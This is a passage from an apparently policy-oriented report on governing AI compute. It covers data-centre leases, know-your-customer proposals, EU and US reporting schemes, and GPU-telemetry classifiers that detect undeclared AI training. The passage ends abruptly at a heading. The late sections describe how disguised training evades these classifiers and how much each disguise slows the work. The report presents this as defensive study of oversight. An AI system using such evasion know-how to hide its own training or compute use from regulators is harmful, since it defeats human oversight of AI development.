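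Ending its contract with Meta would cost CoreWeave much less than ending a lease would cost a landlord. If CoreWeave terminates because Meta has failed to correct a serious breach, Meta owes all the remaining fees, minus whatever CoreWeave earns by reselling the machines reserved for Meta. CoreWeave might still hesitate to punish such a large customer.

The agreement also contains a form of *flow-down clause*, which obliges a party to impose its own duties on others. Any subcontractor CoreWeave uses must accept the duties CoreWeave owes Meta, which protects Meta as the customer. A workload rule would need a flow-down clause that worked in the opposite direction, from the provider to its customers and then to those customers' own customers.

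How much a provider can see depends on what it sells. In another agreement, CoreWeave distinguishes its own systems from the "Customer Environment", which the customer deploys or manages. A CoreWeave loan document published by Boardroom Alpha refers to "bare metal compute services for OpenAI". *Bare metal* means that the customer rents whole physical servers, usually with none of the provider's software between the customer's programs and the hardware. CoreWeave would still know how many servers OpenAI was renting, but might see less of what the servers were doing than if OpenAI used CoreWeave's own tools for training and serving models.

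### Duties that a law could add

A *know-your-customer duty* is a legal duty to identify customers and check what they intend to do. Banks have had such duties for decades. Egan and Heim propose extending them to compute providers, and Heim and colleagues set out a wider role for those companies. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule for companies that rent out computers over the internet. Later that year, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of large AI models.

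| Proposal | Who would have duties | What triggers them | What they would record | Position by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egan and Heim | Compute providers, perhaps including companies that use their own machines | A customer nears a set number of operations, at first about what GPT-4's training took | Identity, owners, purpose, anyone who rents the computing onward, and broad patterns of use | Apparently not enacted in the US |
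| Heim and colleagues | Compute providers, including those that serve only their own company | Use on the scale of the most advanced AI | Identity, amount of computing and type of workload | Apparently not enacted as a full scheme |
| Commerce Department | US cloud providers and foreign resellers of their services | A customer opens an account; separately, a foreign customer trains a large model with potential for cyberattacks | Name, address, payment details, contact details and internet addresses; details of the training | Apparently never made final |
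| SB 1047 | Operators of computing clusters capable of at least 10²⁰ operations per second | A customer uses enough computing to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, costing over $100 million | Identity, purpose, payment details, internet addresses and times of access | Vetoed in September 2024 |

None of these proposals is aimed at an operator that supplies only a building, power and cooling, because such an operator can only partly fill the four roles that Heim and colleagues give compute providers. Those roles are to protect models from theft, keep records of use, check some facts about a workload, and restrict customers that break the rules. The operator can guard the doors and record electricity use, but it has almost no way to check a workload and can restrict one only by cutting off the machines.

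Egan and Heim's trigger relies on a calculation that a provider can make from its bills:

operations = number of chips × seconds of use × operations per second for each chip.

If a customer rents 1,000 accelerators for 30 days, and each can perform 10¹⁵ operations per second, the customer can perform at most about 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations. The provider would start its checks before the customer reached the threshold and would report customers that matched a government's description of high risk.

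What a customer uses computing for is much harder to check than how much it uses. Egan and Heim acknowledge that providers can ask customers what they plan to do but may be unable to verify the answer, since both training and inference can need enormous amounts of computing. Some providers sell confidential computing, which is meant to stop even the provider from seeing the customer's data. Egan and Heim suggest looking at how the customer has asked for its chips to be networked, and Heim and colleagues think providers could often use basic technical data to distinguish training from inference.

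Customers could also split a project into smaller jobs or spread it across several providers. Some people have split their cash between days and accounts in a similar way, because US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 in a day. To detect split projects, providers would have to share information about their customers, which US competition law may restrict.

The history of banking also shows that a duty to report needs enforcement. Egan and Heim describe low compliance with the US bank-reporting law from 1972 to 1985, when regulators didn't enforce it. After a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985, reports rose sharply, though customers became more evasive. US financial institutions spent an estimated $40.7 billion on compliance in 2022, but Egan and Heim expect a much smaller burden for computing because their threshold would affect only a few customers and providers.

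The Commerce Department's proposal included a flow-down duty, under which a US provider would have had to make its foreign resellers identify their customers and stop dealing with resellers that refused. But the proposed training reports would have covered only foreign customers, so an American developer could have trained a model of any size without triggering a report. President Trump revoked the executive order behind these reports in January 2025. The customer identification plan also rested on a 2021 order, but no final rule appears to have followed.

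SB 1047 would have covered domestic customers too. Operators of computing clusters would have had to keep records for seven years, give them to California's attorney general on request, and be able to promptly shut down a customer's training runs and models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting mainly to its focus on the largest and most expensive models. A narrower successor, SB 53, became law in September 2025 without the cluster duties.

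The threshold in SB 1047 would also have left out some large providers. If the compute provider in the invented building had as much computing power per megawatt as Denton, its 30 megawatts would give about 5.7 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, a little over half the threshold. Yet at top speed its machines could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 20 days. The bill didn't specify how precise the arithmetic had to be, so counting less precise operations might have put the same machines above the threshold.

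### A clause for the invented building

The invented building has an owner, an operator and three tenants: a compute provider, an engineering firm and a bank. All three leases could include a clause like this:

> Before installing equipment, and every January, the Tenant must declare what share of its power it uses for AI training, AI inference and other computing. The Tenant must give 30 days' notice before raising any rack's power by more than half, and must correct its declaration within 14 days if any share changes by ten percentage points or more. Once a year, an independent auditor may inspect the Tenant's equipment lists, power records and job schedules, but not its data, code or models. The auditor must report only whether the declaration is accurate. The Tenant must include these terms in every contract that lets another party install equipment in the building or run its own programs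 on the Tenant's machines, and must require that party to do the same. If the Tenant does not correct a false or missing declaration within 30 days, the Operator must inform the public authority, despite any duty of confidentiality, and may suspend power to the equipment concerned.

The owner signs the leases, but the operator has the meters and switches, so the two companies need a matching agreement that obliges the operator to collect the declarations and act on them. The leases would also have to name the authority and give it a right to enforce the clause. Otherwise, the authority would depend on the owner and the operator to act against tenants that pay them.

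The clause works best for the bank. When the bank replaces servers in 8-kilowatt racks with inference machines that draw 15 kilowatts a rack, it has to give notice. If it doesn't, the operator's meters will show the increase. But the bank doesn't have to correct its declaration until AI uses 1.5 megawatts, or 100 of the new racks. AI already takes half of the building's computing power, so the first new rack pushes it above half. A rule that depended on AI's share of that power would need more precise declarations.

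The bank and the operator could also disagree about what counts as AI. Many banks have long used statistical models to detect fraud, and the clause gives no test for distinguishing these from AI inference. If the bank ran small AI models on its old servers, the servers' power use might hardly change, and the operator would have no reason to ask what they were running.

For the engineering firm, the clause depends almost entirely on honesty and the annual audit. If the firm started training AI models to predict airflow, using the same 40-kilowatt racks that run its simulations, the operator would see the same power and heat as before. An auditor might find the change in the job schedules, but perhaps not for a year, and only if the job names reveal what the jobs do.

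The compute provider has to add up its customers' declarations to make its own. It can check how many chips each customer rents, but it has to rely on the customer or on technical signs to tell training from inference. A customer could declare inference and use spare machines for training at night. The provider is still much better placed than the operator to notice this, because it can compare the declaration with its own records of chips and network traffic.

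Existing contracts are a more serious obstacle. A provider that had already signed an agreement like CoreWeave's with Meta could not add the new terms without the customer's consent. That agreement permits disclosure when a law requires it, but a requirement in the provider's lease would not qualify. The provider could therefore have to break its customer contract to comply with its lease. A statute that required the declarations would remove this conflict, though it might still have to give companies time to amend their contracts.

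The longer the chain of leases, the more contracts the clause can be left out of. TeraWulf, a bitcoin miner that has moved into AI data centres, has disclosed a chain in which Somerset leases 43.5 acres to a TeraWulf subsidiary. The subsidiary subleases the land to Akela Data, which leases data-centre space to the compute provider Fluidstack, the "sub-subtenant". A clause in the first lease would have to be repeated in the sublease and in Fluidstack's lease to bind Fluidstack, and in another contract to bind Fluidstack's customers. If any company left it out, those further down the chain would not be bound by it.

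The flow-down also needs a limit. The sample clause extends it only to companies that run their own programs on the machines, so people who only send questions to a chatbot don't have to declare anything. If a hospital pays an AI developer to adjust a finished model using the hospital's records, the developer runs the program, so it has to count the work as training.

The remedy is fairly precise for the bank and the engineering firm, because the operator can cut power to the racks concerned. It is much less precise for the compute provider, whose customers may share halls and move between machines. If one customer lies, the provider can suspend that customer's account, but the operator may not know which racks to switch off. If the provider itself makes the false declaration, the operator might have to cut off all 30 megawatts, including machines used by customers who told the truth. If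 the tenants all pay the same rent per kilowatt, ending the provider's lease would also cost the owner half its rent.

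## The view that workloads should be reported to the government

A contract binds only the companies that sign it, and a landlord may not want to enforce it against a paying tenant. A legislature can avoid both problems by placing a reporting duty directly on each company. A *workload disclosure* law would require tenants or operators to tell a public authority which categories of workload they run, such as training, inference and non-AI computing.

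### What a legal duty adds

If companies reported their workloads to one authority, they would all use the same definitions and cover the same dates, so officials could add up the figures for a town, a grid region or a country. At Denton, an outsider has to piece the chain together from scattered records. Workload clauses in private leases wouldn't fix this, because each landlord could define training or inference differently and keep the answers private.

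A law can also require reports from companies that have no obligations to the landlord, such as CoreWeave's colocation customers at Ellendale and the customers that rent CoreWeave's machines over a network. It can cover companies that own both their building and their computers, which have no lease that could include a reporting clause. It can also override confidentiality terms in existing contracts.

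The state can also punish a false report without waiting for a landlord to act against its own tenant. In the United States, anyone who knowingly makes a materially false statement to a federal agency already risks up to five years in prison. *A Transparency-Based Approach to Regulating the Resource Footprint of U.S. Data Centers* (Agarwal and Beharry, 2025), a policy paper by two Stanford students, proposes graded penalties for reports on energy and water. A company would receive a warning for a late report, a fine for an incomplete one, and a fine and possibly a lawsuit for a fraudulent one. Fines would rise with the company's worth, and sites above 50 megawatts would need an outside audit every year. A legislature could attach the same penalties to reports on workloads.

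### The European Union's annual reports

The European Union already requires operators to report every year on the energy and water use of any data centre with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment, under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024). The first reports were due by 15 September 2024 and the second by 15 May 2025, each covering the previous calendar year.

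A report identifies the site, its owner and its operator. It also gives the electricity used by the whole site and by the computers alone, the floor area, water use, waste heat, refrigerants, renewable energy, the capacity of servers and storage, and the data traffic in and out. None of these items describes the workloads. The closest is server capacity, which operators work out from a standard performance rating. One permitted method is to look up the rating by the part number of a server's CPU, its general-purpose processor, so the result is a poor guide to accelerators. Operators don't have to count their accelerators, although the European Commission, on its web page about the scheme, attributes the expected growth in data centres' electricity use mainly to accelerated computing for AI.

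Officials can use the reports to calculate a rough physical proxy for workloads, by dividing installed power by the floor area of the computer rooms. The European Commission's *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability of data centres in EU* (2025), a study of the first reports, charts this power density for the sites. In the invented building, the figure would average the bank's 8-kilowatt racks with the compute provider's much denser ones.

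National governments can see every report from their own territory, and the Commission can see them all. Both must keep the figures for individual sites confidential, and the public database shows only national and EU-wide totals and averages. Operators must also publish information about their sites, except for trade secrets. Verizon (2026) published this information for a French colocation site with 764 kilowatts of installed computing equipment. Its disclosure names a contact person and describes the backup for power and cooling.

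Whoever runs the building must report. A compute provider that puts its machines in another company's hall is a "colocation customer", and the operator files the report. If the same provider leased a powered shell and ran the power and cooling itself, it would be the operator and would have to report. The report doesn't include the names of the provider's customers in either case.

### Figures that colocation operators don't have

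Colocation operators have to report on servers they don't own. *Energy Efficiency Directive*, a guide from the European Data Centre Association (EUDCA), notes that the operators also have no access to their clients' equipment. While the Commission was drafting the rules, the technology industry association DIGITALEUROPE (2024) asked it to be lenient and to clarify which figures these operators could disclose.

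The final regulation makes several allowances:

- Operators need to cover only servers and storage installed since the regulation took effect in June 2024.
- Colocation operators may extrapolate from equipment that accounts for at least 90 per cent of the new equipment's power demand.
- In the first two rounds, a colocation operator that couldn't gather enough data on capacity had to indicate what percentage of its computer-room floor its figures covered.
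- Colocation operators may collect figures from their customers through "an anonymous internal reporting mechanism".

The anonymous mechanism is meant to protect confidentiality and prevent anti-competitive behaviour, according to Inside Energy & Environment's *New Sustainability Reporting Requirements for Data Centers in the EU* (2024). As of August 2024, the Commission had not yet explained how the mechanism should work.

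Electricity use is easier to measure than workload. *AI, Climate, and Regulation* (Ebert, Alder and colleagues, 2024) describes a study for the Commission that rejected metering each customer's machines as impractical, because colocation operators have no direct access to them. The study recommended metering at the uninterruptible power supply, the battery-backed equipment that feeds the computers, which the operator can reach. Nothing in the operator's part of the building measures workload in a similar way, so a workload report has to come from the tenants.

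Anonymous collection would work poorly for a report on tenants' workloads. It works for a total, such as petabytes of storage, because nobody needs to know how much each customer contributed. But if one tenant described training as inference, an operator that had collected the answers anonymously could not tell the authority which tenant had given the false answer. Anonymity would also give tenants little protection in a building with only three of them, since the operator would recognise the tenant with 30 megawatts.

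### How many operators have reported

According to the Green Web Foundation, which campaigns for a greener internet, the number of data centres that reported was about 36 per cent of the number that researchers working for the Commission had expected. The expected number is an estimate, so the true share could be somewhat higher or lower. The foundation knew of no consequences for those that didn't report. The regulation leaves penalties to the member states.

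Many of the reports that did arrive had gaps. Techzine's *New EU rules stall due to lack of data center data* reported that many operators in the first round lacked sufficient or accurate data. The Uptime Institute (2025), a data-centre certification company, found that 27 per cent of the reporting facilities in the Netherlands gave no figures for total energy use or for the computers' energy use. Those facilities had 48 per cent of all the reported space, so on average they were about two and a half times as large as the rest. An authority that relied on the remaining reports would therefore have the least information about larger sites, which are the most important to monitor.

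These figures weaken the case for reporting but don't refute it. The first rounds were new to everyone, and a scheme with no known consequences for failing to report is a poor test of one that imposes fines. The figures do suggest that a legal duty alone won't produce a complete record, even for electricity, which operators can meter themselves.

### The label proposed in September 2026

On 21 September 2026 the Commission published a second act, the *Commission Delegated Regulation establishing a common Union rating scheme for data centres* (2026), which would turn the reports into public labels. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, had two months to examine it, according to The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026). That period was due to end in late November unless either asked for more time.

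*Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026), by the law firm Linklaters, summarises an earlier Commission draft from July. The draft would grade data centres from A to G for energy and water efficiency, with the first labels due by 15 August 2027. Sites below 500 kilowatts, and those still being designed or built, could join voluntarily. Data centres that support defence and civil protection would be exempt.

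The energy grade depends on power usage effectiveness (PUE). Under the European Commission's *Annexes to the Delegated Act* (2026), part of the March draft, a site earns an A at 1.15 or below and a D between 1.35 and 1.5. The invented building would therefore get an A with a PUE of 1.10 and a D with 1.39, whatever its tenants compute. The label would also show the site's name, operator, location and size category, but the top category starts at 10 megawatts, so a 60-megawatt building and a 600-megawatt campus would be in the same category.

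The July draft would require operators to measure the computers' electricity use at the racks. Operators could then tell from their meters that the bank had replaced 8-kilowatt racks with 15-kilowatt ones, but the report would contain only the total.

The March draft also removed the data-traffic items. Its main text, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2026), explains that the label wouldn't use them and that parts of the industry had trouble reporting them. They were a weak clue to workload anyway. A site that answers users' requests has to exchange data with them, while a training run can go on for weeks with little outside traffic. But a weather simulation can too, so low traffic doesn't show that a site is training AI.

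The March draft would add a line for any outside certification of the data. According to Linklaters, a review due by the end of 2028 could consider auditing part of what operators report. The Uptime Institute's *Draft EED delegated regulation sidesteps critical issues* (2026) criticised the draft for ignoring the efficiency of the computers themselves. To grade that efficiency, the Commission would need to know how much useful work the computers do per kilowatt-hour, which would require at least some information about their workloads.

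Another chance to add such items may come soon. The Commission is consulting on minimum performance standards until 14 December 2026 and plans a legislative proposal for the second quarter of 2027, according to ManagEnergy's *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres* (2026).

### American surveys and bills

As of May 2026, no US federal law required private data centres to report their energy or water use, according to Compute Law Blog's *Energy and water use reporting for AI data centers*. The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the government's energy statistics agency, has tried to collect the figures through voluntary surveys. In a 2021 pilot covering 50 buildings, it completed 12 interviews and confirmed only nine of the buildings as data centres. Only one of 20 private data centres responded. Ninety per cent of the answers on the number of servers were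 missing. A workload report would need a count of accelerators, which companies may be even more reluctant to disclose.

In 2026 the EIA began three larger pilots in Texas, Washington state, and the area in and around northern Virginia, aimed at 196 companies with 1,066 facilities. These pilots were also voluntary and covered energy, cooling, site characteristics and servers. The EIA planned to finish them by late September and then prepare a compulsory national survey. Such a survey needs approval from the White House budget office after a public comment period, which can take months.

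H.R. 6984, the Data Center Transparency Act, which Representative Rob Menendez of New Jersey introduced in January 2026, would make energy reporting compulsory. The Energy Information Administration would collect energy figures from every US data centre twice a year and publish totals by state, while the Environmental Protection Agency would report quarterly on water and emissions. The bill uses a 2007 law's definition of a data centre, which covers any facility used mainly to process, store and transmit digital information, whether or not it runs AI.

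Representative LaMonica McIver, also of New Jersey, introduced the AI Data Center Site Selection Transparency Act in April. Developers would have to disclose a site's location at least 180 days before taking any definitive step towards building. They would also have to disclose its expected electricity use, water use, cooling needs and environmental effects. The bill would restrict nondisclosure agreements with public bodies and treat violations as unfair or deceptive business practices. The 180-day deadline suits residents who want to object, but it is often too early for a report on workloads.

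None of these federal bills had become law by May 2026. The federal moratorium bill would also lead to quarterly reports, but they would not have to cover workloads.

New York's Senate Bill S9960, introduced in December 2024, would have required more environmental detail than the EU does, but it failed. Dietrich's *US state drafts plan for data center regulations* (2025), an Uptime Institute analysis, counts 29 reporting requirements in the bill, only five of which are also in the EU's energy rules. Before construction, developers of sites able to draw 5 megawatts or more would have had to give the state's utility regulator projections of jobs, energy, water and air pollution. The bill's definitions were loose enough that anyone operating even a single rack would apparently have had to file an annual report with the state.

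The Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, recommends reports on electricity and water in *How Colorado Can Mandate Data Center Transparency* (2026), along with monitors at the site boundary for air quality and temperature. None of the state's 68 operating data centres is as large as 100 megawatts, but five of at least that size are planned or under construction, so Colorado could set its reporting rules before the largest sites open.

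The AI Now Institute's *Require Comprehensive Reporting* proposes a public database in which every project would have to name its developer, shell companies, financers and "data center operators and/or end users", before opening and every year afterwards. A project that failed to disclose properly could lose its permit. The database would reveal more of the chain of companies and help an official find the right one to question. But the words "and/or" might let a project name its operator and leave out the AI developer that uses the machines.

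Companies resist even reports on energy and water. According to Compute Law Blog, the main US trade association argues that compulsory reporting unfairly penalises one industry, and large technology companies say that competitors could use water figures to work out a site's design. Governors of California and New Jersey have vetoed reporting bills, and New Jersey's governor recommended making the data anonymous. Confidential filing, as in the EU's database, would address the concern about competitors but prevent residents and journalists from checking the reports.

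### The federal rules that came closest

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, was closer to workload disclosure than any of these energy schemes is. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. Companies developing the most powerful AI models had to tell the government about the models' training, the security of the finished models and the results of safety tests. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power.

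The order's provisional thresholds covered training runs that used more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. They also covered any cluster of machines that sat in one data centre, shared a fast network, and could together perform more than 10²⁰ operations per second.

In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making these reports quarterly. This was separate from its January proposal on cloud providers' customers. US companies would have reported training runs and clusters above similar thresholds, including those planned for the next six months, and then had 30 days to answer the department's questions. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the department apparently never finalized the rule.

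The order gave each reporting duty to a company that could fulfil it. If Denton's machines form one cluster, its computing capacity is about five times the order's threshold. CoreWeave, which possesses the machines, would have had to report the cluster, and OpenAI, if it is the user, would have had to report any large enough training run. Core Scientific, which runs the building, would have had nothing to report. But the order didn't require anyone to report how much of a cluster was running inference. The cluster rule, which used the same computing threshold as California's SB 1047, also wouldn't have applied to the compute provider in the invented building.

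The table compares the schemes. For the American bills and proposals, a dash marks a term that the summaries cited above don't mention.

| Scheme | Who reports | Minimum size | Main contents | Workload? | Who sees the data | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU rules of 2024 | Operators | 500 kW of computing equipment | Energy, water, heat, floor area, server capacity | No | Governments and the Commission; the public sees totals and what operators publish | Left to member states |
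| EU label, in the 2026 drafts | Operators | 500 kW; smaller sites may join | Energy and water grades, energy sources | No | Everyone | Left to member states |
| EIA pilots of 2026 | Selected companies, voluntarily | – | Energy, cooling, servers | No | EIA | None |
| H.R. 6984 | Data centres | None | Energy | No | EIA; the public sees state totals | – |
| Site-selection bill | Developers | – | Location, energy, water, cooling, environmental effects | No | Everyone | As for unfair or deceptive practices |
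| New York's S9960 | Developers and operators | 5 MW before construction | Jobs, energy, water, air pollution | No | State agencies and the public | – |
| Colorado proposal | Data centres | – | Electricity, water, air quality, temperature | No | Officials, utilities and residents | – |
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | AI developers and holders of clusters | 10²⁶ operations, or 10²⁰ per second | Training, security, safety tests; clusters' location and power | Large training runs only | Federal government | Up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both |
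| Commerce Department, September 2024 (apparently never final) | AI developers and holders of clusters | As above | As above, every quarter | Large training runs only | Commerce Department | As above |

### A workload report for the invented building

A minimal workload report could list the share of computing capacity in each workload category, the number of accelerators, the date of the last change, and the name of a person responsible for the answers. No single company in the hypothetical building could provide all four for every tenant.

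| Line | Owner and operator | Compute provider | Provider's customers | Engineering firm and bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share by category | No; they know only each tenant's power | Only by adding up its customers' answers | Yes, for the machines they rent | Yes |
| Accelerators | No | Yes | Only the number they rent | Yes |
| Last change | Only if power or cooling changed | Yes for hardware; customers must tell it about changes in use | Yes for their own use | Yes |
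| Responsible person | Yes, for a list of tenants and their power | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Suppose that the bank has converted 200 racks to inference, with eight accelerators in each. At 15 kilowatts per rack, they draw 3 megawatts. The compute provider's customers use 12 megawatts for training and 18 for inference, and the engineering firm runs its simulations on accelerators too. The completed reports might look like this:

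| Tenant | Training | Inference | Other computing | Accelerators | Last change | Responsible person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute provider | 12 MW | 18 MW | 0 | 20,000 | 2 November 2026 | Head of operations |
| Engineering firm | 0 | 0 | 15 MW | 7,500 | 14 March 2025 | Chief engineer |
| Bank | 0 | 3 MW | 12 MW | 1,600 | 9 June 2026 | Head of infrastructure |
| Whole building | 12 MW (20%) | 21 MW (35%) | 27 MW (45%) | 29,100 | 2 November 2026 | – |

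The reports would show that AI now takes 55 per cent of the computers' power. The accelerator count would also help an official decide where to look. The engineering firm has thousands of accelerators and declares no AI, which may well be true but is worth checking. The form would need to include each chip's model as well as the number of chips, because one new accelerator can do the work of several old ones.

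Each tenant above a certain size should have to file and sign its own report, because the operator can't vouch for what tenants do with the chips. The operator would separately give the government a list of tenants and the power supplied to each, so officials could check that no tenant was missing. A tenant such as a bank wouldn't have to reveal its AI plans to the operator, and officials could trace any false answer to whoever gave it.

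The authority would have to decide how to count machines that switch between workloads. One simple rule is to split their capacity in proportion to the time spent on each. If 6 megawatts of accelerators serve users for 16 hours a day and train a model for the other 8, the tenant would report 4 megawatts of inference and 2 of training.

The government would also have to decide whether the minimum size applied to the building or to each tenant. With a threshold of 500 kilowatts per tenant, all three companies in the invented building would report, but nobody would report from a 10-megawatt colocation site where 200 customers use 50 kilowatts each. Applying the threshold to the building would cover those customers, but it would also require 200 forms from tenants that may mostly be running email and payroll.

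An annual form on the EU's timetable would be too slow for some purposes. If the bank had converted its racks in January 2026, the change wouldn't have had to appear in a report until May 2027, 16 months later. An authority that needed to know when AI passed half of the building's power could require an update within 30 days whenever a category's share of a tenant's capacity moved by one percentage point. For the bank, one point is 150 kilowatts, or ten of the new racks.

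## The view that the computing itself should be measured

Supporters of measurement would check a tenant's workload report against the activity of its chips, because the tenant's answers may be wrong. In the invented building, the engineering firm declares that it has 7,500 accelerators and runs no AI on them. An official who doubts this can't settle the question by looking at the racks or the electricity meter. But every computation draws power, uses memory and moves data, and the patterns differ between workloads. A monitor might recognise these patterns without access to the tenant's code, data or models.

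Measurement would also be much faster than an annual report, because chips can report their activity every second.

### The physical traces of training

A training step has three phases. In the *forward pass*, the model processes data and makes predictions. In the *backward pass*, the chips calculate how each of the model's internal numbers contributed to the errors. In the *optimizer update*, they adjust those numbers. Inference needs only the forward pass.

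Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, argue that the difference between training and inference is hard to hide. Training adds a backward pass, which takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training on a page of text takes roughly three times as much computation as inference on it. A developer can spread the extra work over a longer period or do less training, but can't train the model without the backward pass.

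In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) found that the optimizer update causes a brief, deep dip in a GPU's power draw, probably because memory speed limits how fast the GPU can do the arithmetic.

Some kinds of inference resemble training more than others. Processing a prompt depends mostly on the GPU's arithmetic units, while generating an answer depends more on the speed of the memory. On one GPU model, Rahman and Tajdari tried 286 set-ups that did no training, and in 101 of them the ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic fell within the range for training. A single measurement can therefore mislead, so a monitor has to look at how the readings change over time.

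### From readings to a verdict

A *classifier* is a program that sorts things into categories after learning from labelled examples. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier works as follows:

1. Once a second, software collects nine readings from the GPU. They are the activity of its processing units, the activity of its memory, the amount of memory in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and the rates at which data enters and leaves the chip. NVIDIA's GPUs already supply these readings, and collecting them doesn't noticeably slow the workload.
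2. The program divides the readings into windows, usually of 30 seconds. Each window contains 270 numbers.
3. It calculates 166 features of each window, such as the average power, how much the power varied, and whether it rose and fell in a regular rhythm.
4. It passes the features through 400 decision trees. Each tree is a series of yes-or-no tests, which the program built earlier from windows whose workload the researchers knew.
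5. It combines the trees' results into a probability that the GPU is training a model, and raises an alarm if the probability is above a chosen threshold.

The version meant for practical use first separates AI from other computing, then separates training from inference. The second stage relies on patterns in power and memory rather than absolute levels, which makes it less dependent on the type of chip. Enforcing a town's moratorium on AI data centres would require only the first stage, while enforcing a rule about new models would require both.

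Neither stage measures the size of a training run. Adjusting a small model for an afternoon and building a large one over months both count as training. An authority would also need the provider's billing records to apply a threshold based on the number of operations.

### The first classifiers

Much of the early evidence comes from a research computer at MIT with 448 GPUs. In *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022) published seven kinds of GPU readings from 3,430 jobs that they had run and labelled themselves. The jobs used ten types of neural network. One of the team's classifiers identified the type of network in 93 per cent of cases using readings from a minute in the middle of the job, but in only 82 per cent using the first minute, perhaps because different jobs load their data in similar ways.

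Weiss, McDonald and colleagues (2022), in *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques*, raised the accuracy above 95 per cent by summarising each job from start to finish. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, cites this as 95 per cent accuracy in identifying AI training. But all the labelled jobs were AI training, and the classifier only had to tell which network each job was using. The experiment didn't test whether it could tell training from inference, or AI from a weather simulation, and nobody was trying to deceive it.

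The test may also have been easier than it looks. Some jobs used several GPUs, and the researchers appear to have divided the readings at random, so readings from one job could have appeared in both the examples and the test cases.

The MIT results also weaken the claim that readings like these protect privacy, because a competitor can learn something about a model from readings that identify its type of network. Rahman and Tajdari describe their similar readings as revealing nothing about a customer's code or data, which is true only in a direct sense. A law could reduce the risk to privacy by requiring the monitor to send the authority only its verdicts and leave the raw readings with the provider.

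### Tests with disguised training

Rahman and Tajdari tested whether it is possible to tell that a GPU is training a model, which is the question that matters to a regulator. They made 1,404 runs on nine types of NVIDIA GPU, from a laptop chip to recent data-centre chips. Of these, 867 trained models, 352 ran finished models, and 185 did other things, such as scientific simulation, video processing and cryptocurrency mining. In 421 of the training runs, they disguised the work.

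The classifier labelled 98.2 per cent of the half-minute windows correctly. It caught 98.9 per cent of those that contained training and wrongly flagged 3.06 per cent of the others. These rates are per window, so they don't directly give the share of whole jobs that a monitor would catch.

The classifier also worked well on unfamiliar chips. When the researchers trained it on eight GPU models and tested it on the ninth, it was more than 99 per cent accurate every time. It was much less accurate when trained on only one consumer chip, so an authority would need training examples from a range of hardware.

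The researchers then spent five rounds inventing disguises and improving the classifier. The improved classifier's accuracy averaged 95.2 per cent against most disguises it hadn't seen before. The hardest disguises came from the last round, in which the person hiding the training could study an earlier version of the classifier. Accuracy against those fell to between 43 and 87 per cent, depending on the type of disguise. Once the classifier had learned from examples of a disguise, it caught every case. An authority would therefore have good reason to keep its classifier secret and update it often.

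The four kinds of disguise that Gargiulo and Kulp tested also slowed training, by 28 to 69 per cent. At 69 per cent, a developer with 1,000 GPUs would get the work of about 310.

Rahman and Tajdari tested machines with up to eight GPUs. They caught at least 99.6 per cent of disguised training that used several GPUs, and they expect larger runs to be distinctive too, because the chips have to exchange so much data. That is plausible, but eight GPUs are far fewer than the equivalent of about 253,000 H100s at Denton. The tests also left out chips from other makers, including Google and Amazon.

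### Why most alarms could be false

A classifier that is right 98 per cent of the time can still be wrong in most of its alarms. Suppose that tenants declare 10,000 jobs as something other than training, and that 100 of them are in fact training. If the window rates applied to whole jobs, the classifier would produce

100 × 98.9% ≈ 99 correct alarms, and
9,900 × 3.06% ≈ 303 false alarms.

Only 99 of the 402 alarms would be right, or about one in four. In Rahman and Tajdari's own test, 97.4 per cent of the alarms were right, but more than half of the windows in that test contained training. The rarer undeclared training is, the less an alarm means:

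| Undeclared training among 10,000 jobs | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 989 | 275 | 78% |
| 100 | 99 | 303 | 25% |
| 10 | 10 | 306 | 3% |

If the 100 jobs used the disguise that the classifier caught only 43 per cent of the time, about one alarm in eight would be correct.

The absence of an alarm is much more informative than an alarm, at least when nobody is using a good disguise. In the case with 100 undeclared jobs, the classifier would clear about 9,600 jobs, one of them undeclared. An authority could use the classifier to choose which 400 jobs to examine more closely, but shouldn't fine anyone because of an alarm alone.

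Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more training. For half of the alarms to be correct with no more training missed, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 3.06 per cent to about 1 per cent.

### Why more readings may not help

A monitor can check the same job again and again, which might seem to solve the problem. If the errors in different windows were unrelated, each alarm would multiply the odds of training by 98.9 ÷ 3.06, or about 32. With 100 undeclared jobs in 10,000, the odds start at 1 to 99, so

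odds after *n* alarms = (1 ÷ 99) × 32ⁿ.

The probability of training would be about 25 per cent after one alarm, 91 per cent after two and more than 99 per cent after three.

But the errors are probably related. An inference job that resembles training now is likely to resemble it 30 seconds later, because it is still doing the same thing. Rahman and Tajdari's results suggest this too. Their classifier was 98.15 per cent accurate with five-second windows, and never exceeded 99.0 per cent even with windows of up to two minutes. If the errors were unrelated, combining the 24 five-second windows in two minutes should have removed nearly all of them.

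In the extreme case, the classifier would always misclassify the same 3 per cent of innocent jobs. A thousand alarms about one job would then be no stronger evidence than the first, and the official would still have only a one-in-four chance of being right.

A monitor also has more chances to make a mistake when a job is long. A job that runs for a day has 2,880 half-minute windows. At the measured rate, an innocent job would set off about 88 false alarms if the errors were unrelated, so the authority needs a rule for how many windows must look suspicious before it flags the job. Other kinds of evidence, such as the job schedule or the number of chips that exchange data, would usually add more information than another half-minute of the same readings.

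### Who can supply the readings

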